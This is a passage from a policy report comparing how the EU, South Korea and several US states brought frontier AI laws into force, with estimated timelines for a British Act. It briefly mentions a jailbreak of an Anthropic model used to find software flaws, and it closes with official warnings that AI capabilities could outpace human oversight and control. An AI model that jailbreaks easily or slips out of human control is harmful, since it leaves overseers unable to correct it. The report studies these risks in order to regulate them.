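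The 2021 proposal covered particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added these rules after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy argued that developers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise was a short list of binding duties in the Act and a code of practice explaining how to meet them.

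The European Union's AI Act imposed no duties on its first day. *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) spread the duties' starting dates over three years. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of those dates.

| Original date | What begins | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Unchanged |
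| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers | Unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to label AI-generated content | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marking by existing ones |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties on high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

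### Who writes the detail

The Act lists the areas in which AI counts as high-risk, whereas Canada's failed bill left them to regulations. A company selling recruitment software could therefore tell early on that the law would probably cover it, but not exactly what it would have to do, because the Act leaves much of that to other documents.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Example under the AI Act | Legal effect |
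|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Limiting high-risk duties where other product law gives equal protection | Binding |
| Implementing act | The Commission, overseen by a committee of national officials | Common rules for regulatory sandboxes | Binding |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Explaining which systems are high-risk | Not binding on courts |
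| Code of practice | Outside experts, convened by the Commission's AI Office | Explaining how model developers can meet their duties | Voluntary |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Methods for measuring a system's accuracy | Voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply |

Even the simplest of these documents can be late. The Commission published its guidelines on banned practices on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began. That did little harm, since companies could not be fined for breaking the bans until August.

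### The code for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, developers that put a new general-purpose model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies mainly by the 10^25 compute threshold, must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

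The code of practice turns these general duties into instructions. For example, it gives a developer two days to make a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The code has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for the few with the most advanced models.

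The AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, and more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others contributed, according to a Commission announcement republished by Portugal Global, the Portuguese trade agency. The experts went through three drafts. The Act required them to finish by 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began, as Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

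On 1 August the Commission named 26 companies that had signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral among them. Anthropic signed too. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and no large Chinese developer was on the list. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

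Meta still has to obey the Act, even though it has not signed the code. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way, and the Commission has warned that it may get more requests for information. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to concentrate on whether signatories were following the code. Signing reduces a developer's paperwork but does not give it immunity. The recitals to the Omnibus, which explain its purpose, describe the code's legal effect as limited and confirm that following it does not create a presumption of compliance.

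### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the duties on developers of general-purpose models applied but the Commission could not enforce them. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative".

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand documents, test models, restrict access to the EU market and order developers to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

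The Hugging Face breach had happened the month before. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. A duty to report serious incidents had existed for almost a year by then. It may not have covered this one, because the duty applies to models on the EU market and OpenAI was running an internal test. Even if OpenAI had broken the rule, the Commission could not yet have fined it.

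The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. According to Mätzler, developers of the most powerful models had to answer extra questions about how they managed risks. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

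It may struggle to use these powers well. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's AISI has the specialists but lacks the powers.

### Why the standards were late

The rules for high-risk systems depend much more on technical standards. For instance, the Act requires a recruitment tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A developer cannot tell from that word how to measure accuracy or how much is enough. A harmonised standard would supply a method, and a company that followed it would be presumed to meet the requirement.

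In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They had to start before the Act's text was final, and they work by consensus among experts and national delegations, which is slow. No draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when the one on quality management did.

Other preparations were late too. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines by February 2026 on which systems are high-risk, but the law firm Paul, Weiss reported in July that they were still in draft. Member states were supposed to name their supervisory authorities by August 2025. By the following March, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their single contact point, according to 高. A company could therefore have faced binding duties in August 2026 without a standard to follow or a national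 regulator to ask.

Under the Act, the Commission can adopt substitute technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies miss a deadline. These were also late, according to the Omnibus's recitals.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In July 2025 dozens of European companies asked the Commission to postpone the Act's remaining duties for two years. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said there would be no pause. On 19 November the Commission proposed delaying the duties for high-risk systems.

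Late standards were a good reason for the delay, but the European Commission also presented the change in its explanatory memorandum as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive and reduce regulatory burdens. So the delay would have had political support even if the standards had been nearer completion, though it would have been harder to justify.

The Commission wanted high-risk duties to begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards or other help were available, with a final deadline if that never happened. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, and in May 2026 their negotiators agreed on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's plan would have guaranteed companies some time to study the standards, and it would have let the standards bodies, on which industry experts sit, influence when the duties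 began.

The May agreement also:

- banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or of children, from 2 December 2026;
- gave companies until the same date to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market;
- moved AI in machinery from the Act's main rules to separate machinery legislation; and
- gave the AI Office wider powers over AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, including the power to inspect premises.

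Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original high-risk duties were due to begin. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls this "the very last minute". Until then, a careful company had to keep preparing for duties it expected legislators to postpone.

The delay will also have a lasting effect, because the Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that a company can keep selling new copies of such a system. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years, which gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then change as little as possible. Systems intended for public authorities, however,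 must comply by August 2030.

The new dates could slip as well. The Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale, only three months before the first duties apply. It sets no firm deadline for the standards. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to choose between postponing the duties a second time and enforcing rules that companies find hard to interpret.

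Postponing the duties did at least require a public decision, unlike leaving part of a British Act uncommenced. The Commission had to propose a new law, defend it for eight months and accept changes, including the addition of the ban on sexual images.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024. The Act merged 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It was to take effect on 22 January 2026, which gave the government 13 months to write an enforcement decree, the Korean counterpart of British regulations.

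The science ministry planned to publish a draft of the enforcement decree by the end of June 2025 but did not do so until 8 September (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). It held a formal consultation on a revised draft from 12 November to 22 December. Two days later it announced that it would keep the text largely unchanged (Yoo 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, the day before the Act took effect (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*).

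Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains that the Assembly had already amended the Act by then, on 30 December 2025, mostly to promote the use of AI. Some of the changes took effect with the Act in January, and others took effect in July, along with a second decree.

The Act covers generative AI, "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending, and "high-performance" AI, which roughly means frontier models. The first decree settled some important questions:

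- For high-performance AI, it set a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, along with other criteria.
- A foreign company must appoint a representative in South Korea if it has, for example, annual revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million) or a million daily users there.
- To decide whether a system is high-impact, the ministry considers how widely people use it, how it might affect their rights and how severe and frequent the harm could be.

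Companies still found the last of these unclear. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, which Lee cites, 98% did not feel ready to comply. South Korea's human rights commission warned that the vague decree could leave loopholes. Six months after the Act took effect, industry was still asking for a clearer test of what counts as high-impact, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026).

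The EU began to apply safety requirements for frontier AI five months before South Korea, which *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) describes as the first country to set them. Korean officials acknowledged in January that no existing model met all the criteria for high-performance AI, so South Korea's requirements may not have applied to anyone at first.

### A year without fines

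One Korean lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until 2029. The ministry refused to suspend the duties, but it would investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases during a grace period of at least a year, according to the US government's International Trade Administration. It also opened a help desk. According to ministry documents quoted in an analysis published by the IAPP, the grace period should have an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

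Ordinary fines therefore cannot begin before late January 2027, and Lee says the ministry might extend the grace period. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and it applies to just a few breaches, such as failing to appoint a representative or ignoring an order to correct a problem. That is a trivial sum for a large developer, so the threat of an order to suspend a service probably matters more.

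In October 2026, *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reported that the cloud company Amazon Web Services thinks South Korea's approach, which emphasises guidance in the first year, could be a model for other countries. The company has an obvious interest in light regulation, but the argument for a grace period is reasonable for small firms, which received the final rules a day before they had to follow them. It is weaker for frontier developers, which have large legal departments and most of which had already promised at the Seoul summit to do similar things.

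South Korean politicians are already trying to change the Act. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counts nine amending bills between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. Another would make companies decide in advance what their AI agents are allowed to do. Neither proposal had to wait for a government to decide whether South Korea should have an AI law, so passing the Act early may have made it easier to respond to new risks.

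### What fixed dates achieved

| Rules | Law approved | Duties begin | Fines possible | Months from approval to fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | May 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 26 |
| EU: high-risk uses | May 2024 | December 2027 | December 2027 | 42 (originally 26) |
| EU: AI in regulated products | May 2024 | August 2028 | August 2028 | 50 (originally 38) |
| South Korea | December 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 at the earliest | At least 25 |

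Fixed dates made people start work on the detail, whereas Labour's frontier AI bill had no such deadline. The EU's code was finished ten weeks late but still before the duties began, and the South Korean ministry completed its decree a day before its deadline.

The dates did less to ensure that the work was ready. Where the detail was missing, the EU postponed the duties. South Korea kept its date but postponed the penalties. South Korean companies still had to read the rules and begin to comply, while European companies with high-risk systems could put off much of their work.

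The EU's rules for frontier developers are some evidence for passing the Act first, since they began on the date legislators had chosen. The code needed no new legislation, so it did not need time in the European Parliament or a vote among 27 governments. The AI Office could also work with a few dozen companies, whereas the standards had to suit thousands of products. And the experts could build on safety frameworks that several developers had already published under the Seoul commitments.

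The Act's design also created much more pressure to delay the rules for high-risk systems than the rules for models. A developer could release a model and improve its paperwork later, since the Commission would not fine anyone for a year. But the maker of a high-risk system has to complete an assessment before selling it, so a missing standard or assessor could keep a product off the market.

This success has limits. The code is voluntary, Meta did not sign it, and developers had only three weeks to study the final version. Frontier developers also faced no fines for a full year, during which the Hugging Face breach happened. A shorter gap might have been better for duties that need little preparation, such as reporting an incident or giving officials access to a model.

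Legislators had also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself, by implementing act, if the code was not ready or not good enough by 2 August 2025. This gave developers a reason to help finish the code, because refusing might have left them with binding rules over which they had less influence. A similar fallback for high-risk systems did not prevent a delay, because the Commission had not prepared a substitute for the standards in time.

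## The United States: state Acts and federal executive powers

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, but frontier developers there came under two kinds of oversight in 2026. Three states had passed short AI Acts, and federal officials used export control law against one company. The states took one to two years to impose fairly light duties, whereas federal officials cut off users' access to two models in one evening with a single letter.

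### California's two attempts

In February 2024 state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Legislature. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors from 2026. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. The Legislature passed it that August over the objections of OpenAI, Google and Meta. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

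Newsom asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. They published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and took comments on it. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) warned against treating insurance as a replacement for clear liability. The final report, released in June, recommended publication of safety information, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party checks.

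Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the Legislature. He had introduced it in January 2025, mainly to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster. In July he added publishing and reporting duties, which followed much of the experts' advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

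### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was introduced in March 2025 and passed the legislature that June. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The agreed version takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine months later than the legislature's text, which would have taken effect 90 days after signature. The Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

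Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The state modelled it largely on the other two Acts, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but added compulsory annual audits by independent third parties. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers must also run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give monthly updates to the person who raised them. Most other provisions start in January 2027, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the duties on safety frameworks start later, with the audits.

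| Act | Introduced | Signed | First duties | Months from introduction to first duties | Months from signature to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 12 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably January 2025 | July 2026 | January 2027 (audits January 2028) | Up to 24 (audits up to 36) | 6 (audits 18) |

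The Illinois figure is an upper limit. The state numbers its bills in order through a two-year session, so bill 315 probably dates from the first weeks of 2025. But legislators there often replace a bill's whole text, and the frontier AI provisions are probably much newer, since they borrow from Acts that California and New York finished later that year. California's figure is also arguably too high, because the main duties entered SB 53 only in July 2025, less than six months before they began. If the count starts from SB 1047, however, California took nearly 23 months.

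### Why the state Acts were quick

SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took about nine months from introduction to signature, only slightly less than the median of ten and a half months for British technology Acts. The time from enactment to the first main duties differed more. The duties in California's SB 53 began three months after signature, whereas the first main duties under the Online Safety Act began 17 months after Royal Assent.

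One reason is that duties to publish and report need few further rules. A company can write a safety framework without waiting for a regulator to define a safe model, and California's emergency services office mainly had to set up a way to receive reports. The statute already contained the definitions and the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. No minister had to bring the Act into force, because most Californian Acts take effect automatically on the 1 January after the governor signs them.

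The bills were also narrow. They left out copyright, recruitment and policing, and put their heaviest duties on a few rich companies, several of which had already published frameworks under the Seoul commitments. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Opposition had almost disappeared by the time Illinois voted. The state's Senate passed SB 315 by 52 to 5 and its House by 110 to 0, according to the website Anintent, citing NBC News.

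Fixed legislative sessions added pressure to act quickly. California's Legislature stopped work for the year in mid-September 2025, and Newsom then had a month to decide. In Illinois, a bill that passes after 31 May normally cannot take effect until the following June unless three fifths of each house agree. The Illinois House voted on 27 May, four days before that deadline. Such deadlines can also cause a nearly finished bill to fail, so they help most when the text is short.

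American legislators also don't need a place in a government's legislative programme. Wiener could introduce SB 53 and get committees to consider it without Newsom's agreement, which a British backbencher can rarely do without the government's. But he needed Newsom's signature, and he already knew roughly what Newsom would refuse from the veto of SB 1047.

### What the states gave up

No official in the three states can use these Acts to demand a model for testing or order a developer to withdraw one. SB 1047 would have banned the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety rules, so a company with weak rules can comply easily. New York gave up a similar ban in the deal with Hochul, which also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same limits,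 and only its attorney general can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins. A company that sells billions of dollars' worth of AI services a year could treat such fines as a minor cost. California's incident rules are also too narrow to have covered the Hugging Face breach.

The Acts still go further than the Seoul commitments, because California can now take a developer to court for breaking a promise it has published. Illinois's auditors will look for broken promises that outsiders would miss, though they will mostly check a company against rules it wrote itself.

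The three Acts also have effects well beyond their own states. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate these states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market. A framework published for California is also public everywhere. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) therefore describes the Acts as essentially a national framework. That description is fair for transparency, but developers had to deal with the federal government on testing and emergency powers.

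### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic revealed how good its Mythos model was at hacking. The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

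The order created no duty to take part and no rights enforceable in court, and it cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Its test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking might never qualify.

Officials finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported objections from people who usually disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

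### Export controls on Anthropic

The Commerce Department can restrict an AI company without a presidential order. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, it sent Anthropic a letter about its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter immediately required Anthropic to have a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use them. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, because American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

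Lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter because it privately informs one company that it needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one this broadly.

The legal basis was uncertain. The department relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule against exports that might help foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). But since 2009 the department had said in three advisory opinions that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests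 that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

Anthropic and the government also disputed the facts. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the concern was a jailbreak that had been used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the government had made its own assessment of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, although they would review a normal licence application (S&P Global (2026)). Neither side published enough for an outsider to judge who was right about the danger.

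On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, 19 days after the letter. Meanwhile, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Anthropic promised to give federal officials its frontier models for testing before release. The executive order had asked developers to give much the same access voluntarily. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had satisfied the government.

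### A licensing system in practice?

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. He argues this more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Besides the action against Anthropic, he points to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a broad launch. Conner argues that a company that had watched Anthropic lose its best products would not treat such a request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion in June.

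Kessler's evidence to Congress makes Conner's reading hard to dismiss, although two companies are a small sample and the order itself disclaims licensing. When asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was describing a voluntary route with a penalty for avoiding it, which is close to a licence.

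Formal licensing would be better for developers in one respect, because an applicant would know what it had to prove. Tech Policy Press asks what makes a model "covered", and suggests that officials could keep the tests classified but publish a rough screen based on computing power or capability. Without such a screen, a start-up cannot tell whether to allow a month for review. Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other.

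Companies also had limited scope to appeal. The export control Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, which leaves a company with narrower arguments, such as that officials acted entirely outside their powers. A customer, Legion LegalTech, rather than Anthropic, filed the first known lawsuit (The Next Web (2026)). The department lifted the controls a week later, so a judge had little time to rule on them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove suggests that open hostility with the administration could have damaged those plans. Informal pressure may work best on companies for which a dispute would be most harmful at that moment, whether or not their models are the most dangerous.

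The case for speed is still serious. If Fable 5 had let criminals break into hospitals or power stations, waiting even two months for a new statute would have been reckless, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. None of the state Acts would have allowed that action. An Act could keep most of the speed by letting officials halt a model for a few weeks, provided they gave the company written reasons within days and a judge could review them quickly. Anthropic's own statement supported a power to block unsafe models through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Even when Britain passes an emergency Act in one day, Parliament votes publicly on the power before ministers use it.

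### Why Congress has to write more into the Act

Courts would defer less to an agency's reading of a federal AI Act than they would have a few years ago. Under a 1984 decision, *Chevron*, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Fishing companies had challenged a rule that could make them pay about $700 a day for federal observers on their boats. The fisheries Act did not clearly allow or forbid this requirement. The Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still take an agency's expertise into account.

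If Congress told an agency to oversee "dangerous AI models" without defining the term, the agency might decide that it included models a company used only internally. Before 2024, a court would probably have asked whether that interpretation was reasonable. Now it would ask whether the interpretation was the best one, so developers would have more reason to sue.

The Court is even stricter about "major questions", decisions of great economic or political importance, for which an agency needs clear authority from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that a general power to limit pollution from power stations did not let the environmental regulator push the electricity industry from coal towards cleaner sources. A rule that kept frontier models off the market until an agency approved them would probably count as a major question. Unlike British courts, which require clear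 words mainly when a power affects basic rights, American courts may also require them because a policy is important.

These decisions make it risky for Congress to copy Canada's bill and leave the central definitions until later, but Congress does not have to set every number itself. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can expressly let an agency define a term, and judges will then check that the agency stayed within the limits of that power. The safest federal Act would therefore contain the main duties and powers, and state plainly who may update details such as the compute threshold and on what grounds.

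The drawback is that legislators have more to agree on before they vote. State legislatures have an easier task, because state courts do not have to follow either doctrine when they interpret state law, and duties to publish and report leave less to interpret.

### Federal attempts to override the states

A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, which American lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration and many technology companies want a federal law that would pre-empt state AI laws, so that developers do not face up to 50 sets of rules. Congress has so far refused, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

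Trump then tried an executive order, issued on 11 December 2025. It sought to discourage state AI laws and told White House advisers to work with Congress on a uniform federal policy (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It also set up a team in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state Act, so the administration still has to persuade judges or Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the department has joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, but that law covers discrimination by algorithms, not frontier safety.

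Congress has moved from debating whether to override state AI laws to debating what the states would get in return. A draft from June 2026 by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have suspended certain state AI laws for three years while creating federal rules. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Senate negotiators had a stronger draft, which would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws.

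That could be a good exchange, since no state has a power to block a model. But it would be a bad one if Congress cancelled the state duties at once and left the federal duties to regulations that an agency might take years to write. A federal Act could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement took effect.

The talks had stalled by 29 September, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On the same day, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee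 to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord acknowledged that it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Illinois had already done so for audits.

Congress has not overridden any of the three frontier Acts. The New York and Illinois duties begin on 1 January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bills it has not passed by then will lapse.

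## Choosing when to legislate for frontier models

If British ministers started work on a frontier AI Act on 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois duties begin, developers might first face an enforceable duty one year or almost six years later. Much of the difference would come from the kind of bill ministers chose.

### How long a British Act would take

The estimates below compare two bills. The narrow bill would give AISI a right to test frontier models and would require developers to report serious incidents. The bill itself would set the definitions, deadlines, penalties and first compute threshold. The broad bill would create a new regulator for AI across the economy and leave most of the detail to regulations and codes.

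| Months for each stage | Narrow, low | Narrow, middle | Narrow, high | Broad, low | Broad, middle | Broad, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and drafting | 4 | 10 | 16 | 10 | 16 | 35 |
| Passage through Parliament | 6 | 11 | 13 | 11 | 13 | 19 |
| Regulations or codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 14 | 14 |
| Notice before duties begin | 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 24 | 35 | 31 | 46 | 71 |
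| First main duty | January 2028 | January 2029 | December 2029 | August 2029 | November 2030 | December 2032 |

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- Ministers promise the bill publicly on 1 January 2027, and each stage starts when the previous one ends.
- The narrow bill is ready for a King's Speech in May 2027 (low), joins that session late in November 2027 (middle), or waits for a King's Speech in May 2028 (high).
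- The broad bill takes at least until November 2027 to prepare. Its middle figure is the gap between the government's review of telecoms security in July 2019 and the bill that followed. Its high figure is the gap between the white paper on online harms in April 2019 and the Online Safety Bill.
- Passage times come from the nine technology Acts of 2021 to 2025. Six months was the fastest, 11 is the median rounded up, and 13 and 19 were the two slowest.
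- The times for regulations, codes and notice under the broad bill come from the Telecommunications (Security) Act (low) and the Online Safety Act (middle and high).
- For the narrow bill, two months is the customary minimum notice and six is what Illinois gave.
- No election or court case interrupts the work, and penalties apply from the first day. The EU and South Korea each allowed at least a year without fines.

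The broad bill's high case is how long the Online Safety Act took, though it may look like a series of unlikely delays. A narrow bill that was ready for May 2027 and passed at the median pace would fall between the low and middle cases, and its duties would start in the summer of 2028.

In the middle cases, the narrow bill is 22 months faster than the broad one. Of those months, 14 come from not having to write regulations or codes first, six from settling a simpler policy and only two from a quicker passage through Parliament. Officials could shorten the timetable for a broad bill by consulting on draft regulations while MPs were still debating it.

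Parliament must dissolve by July 2029, and a duty would be in force before then only in the narrow bill's low and middle cases. In the narrow bill's high case and the broad bill's middle case, Royal Assent would come in June 2029, a few weeks before the deadline. A new government could then decline to bring the duties into force.

All these totals also understate the delay, because they start after July 2024, when Labour first undertook to legislate. Measured from that date, as lead time usually is, the narrow bill's middle case would take nearly four and a half years.

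### What AI might do in the meantime

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Andy Burnham a letter about companies' use of AI to build AI. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its director of research, Nate Burnikell, believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they called themselves "highly uncertain". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, also quotes their warning that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way. If they are right, a government that waits for clear evidence before starting on a bill will be too late, even if the bill moves as quickly as the fastest case in the table.

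One of the letter's measures is the length of cybersecurity task that AI can complete by itself. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this length had been doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it was doubling in less than five. Over the 24 months of the narrow bill's middle case, tasks would become eight times longer at the slower rate and about 28 times longer at a five-month rate. Over the broad bill's 46 months, they would become about 54 times longer and nearly 600 times longer. It is not safe to assume that a trend this steep will continue for four years, but even an eightfold increase would mean that the law applied to a later generation of models than the one Parliament had debated.

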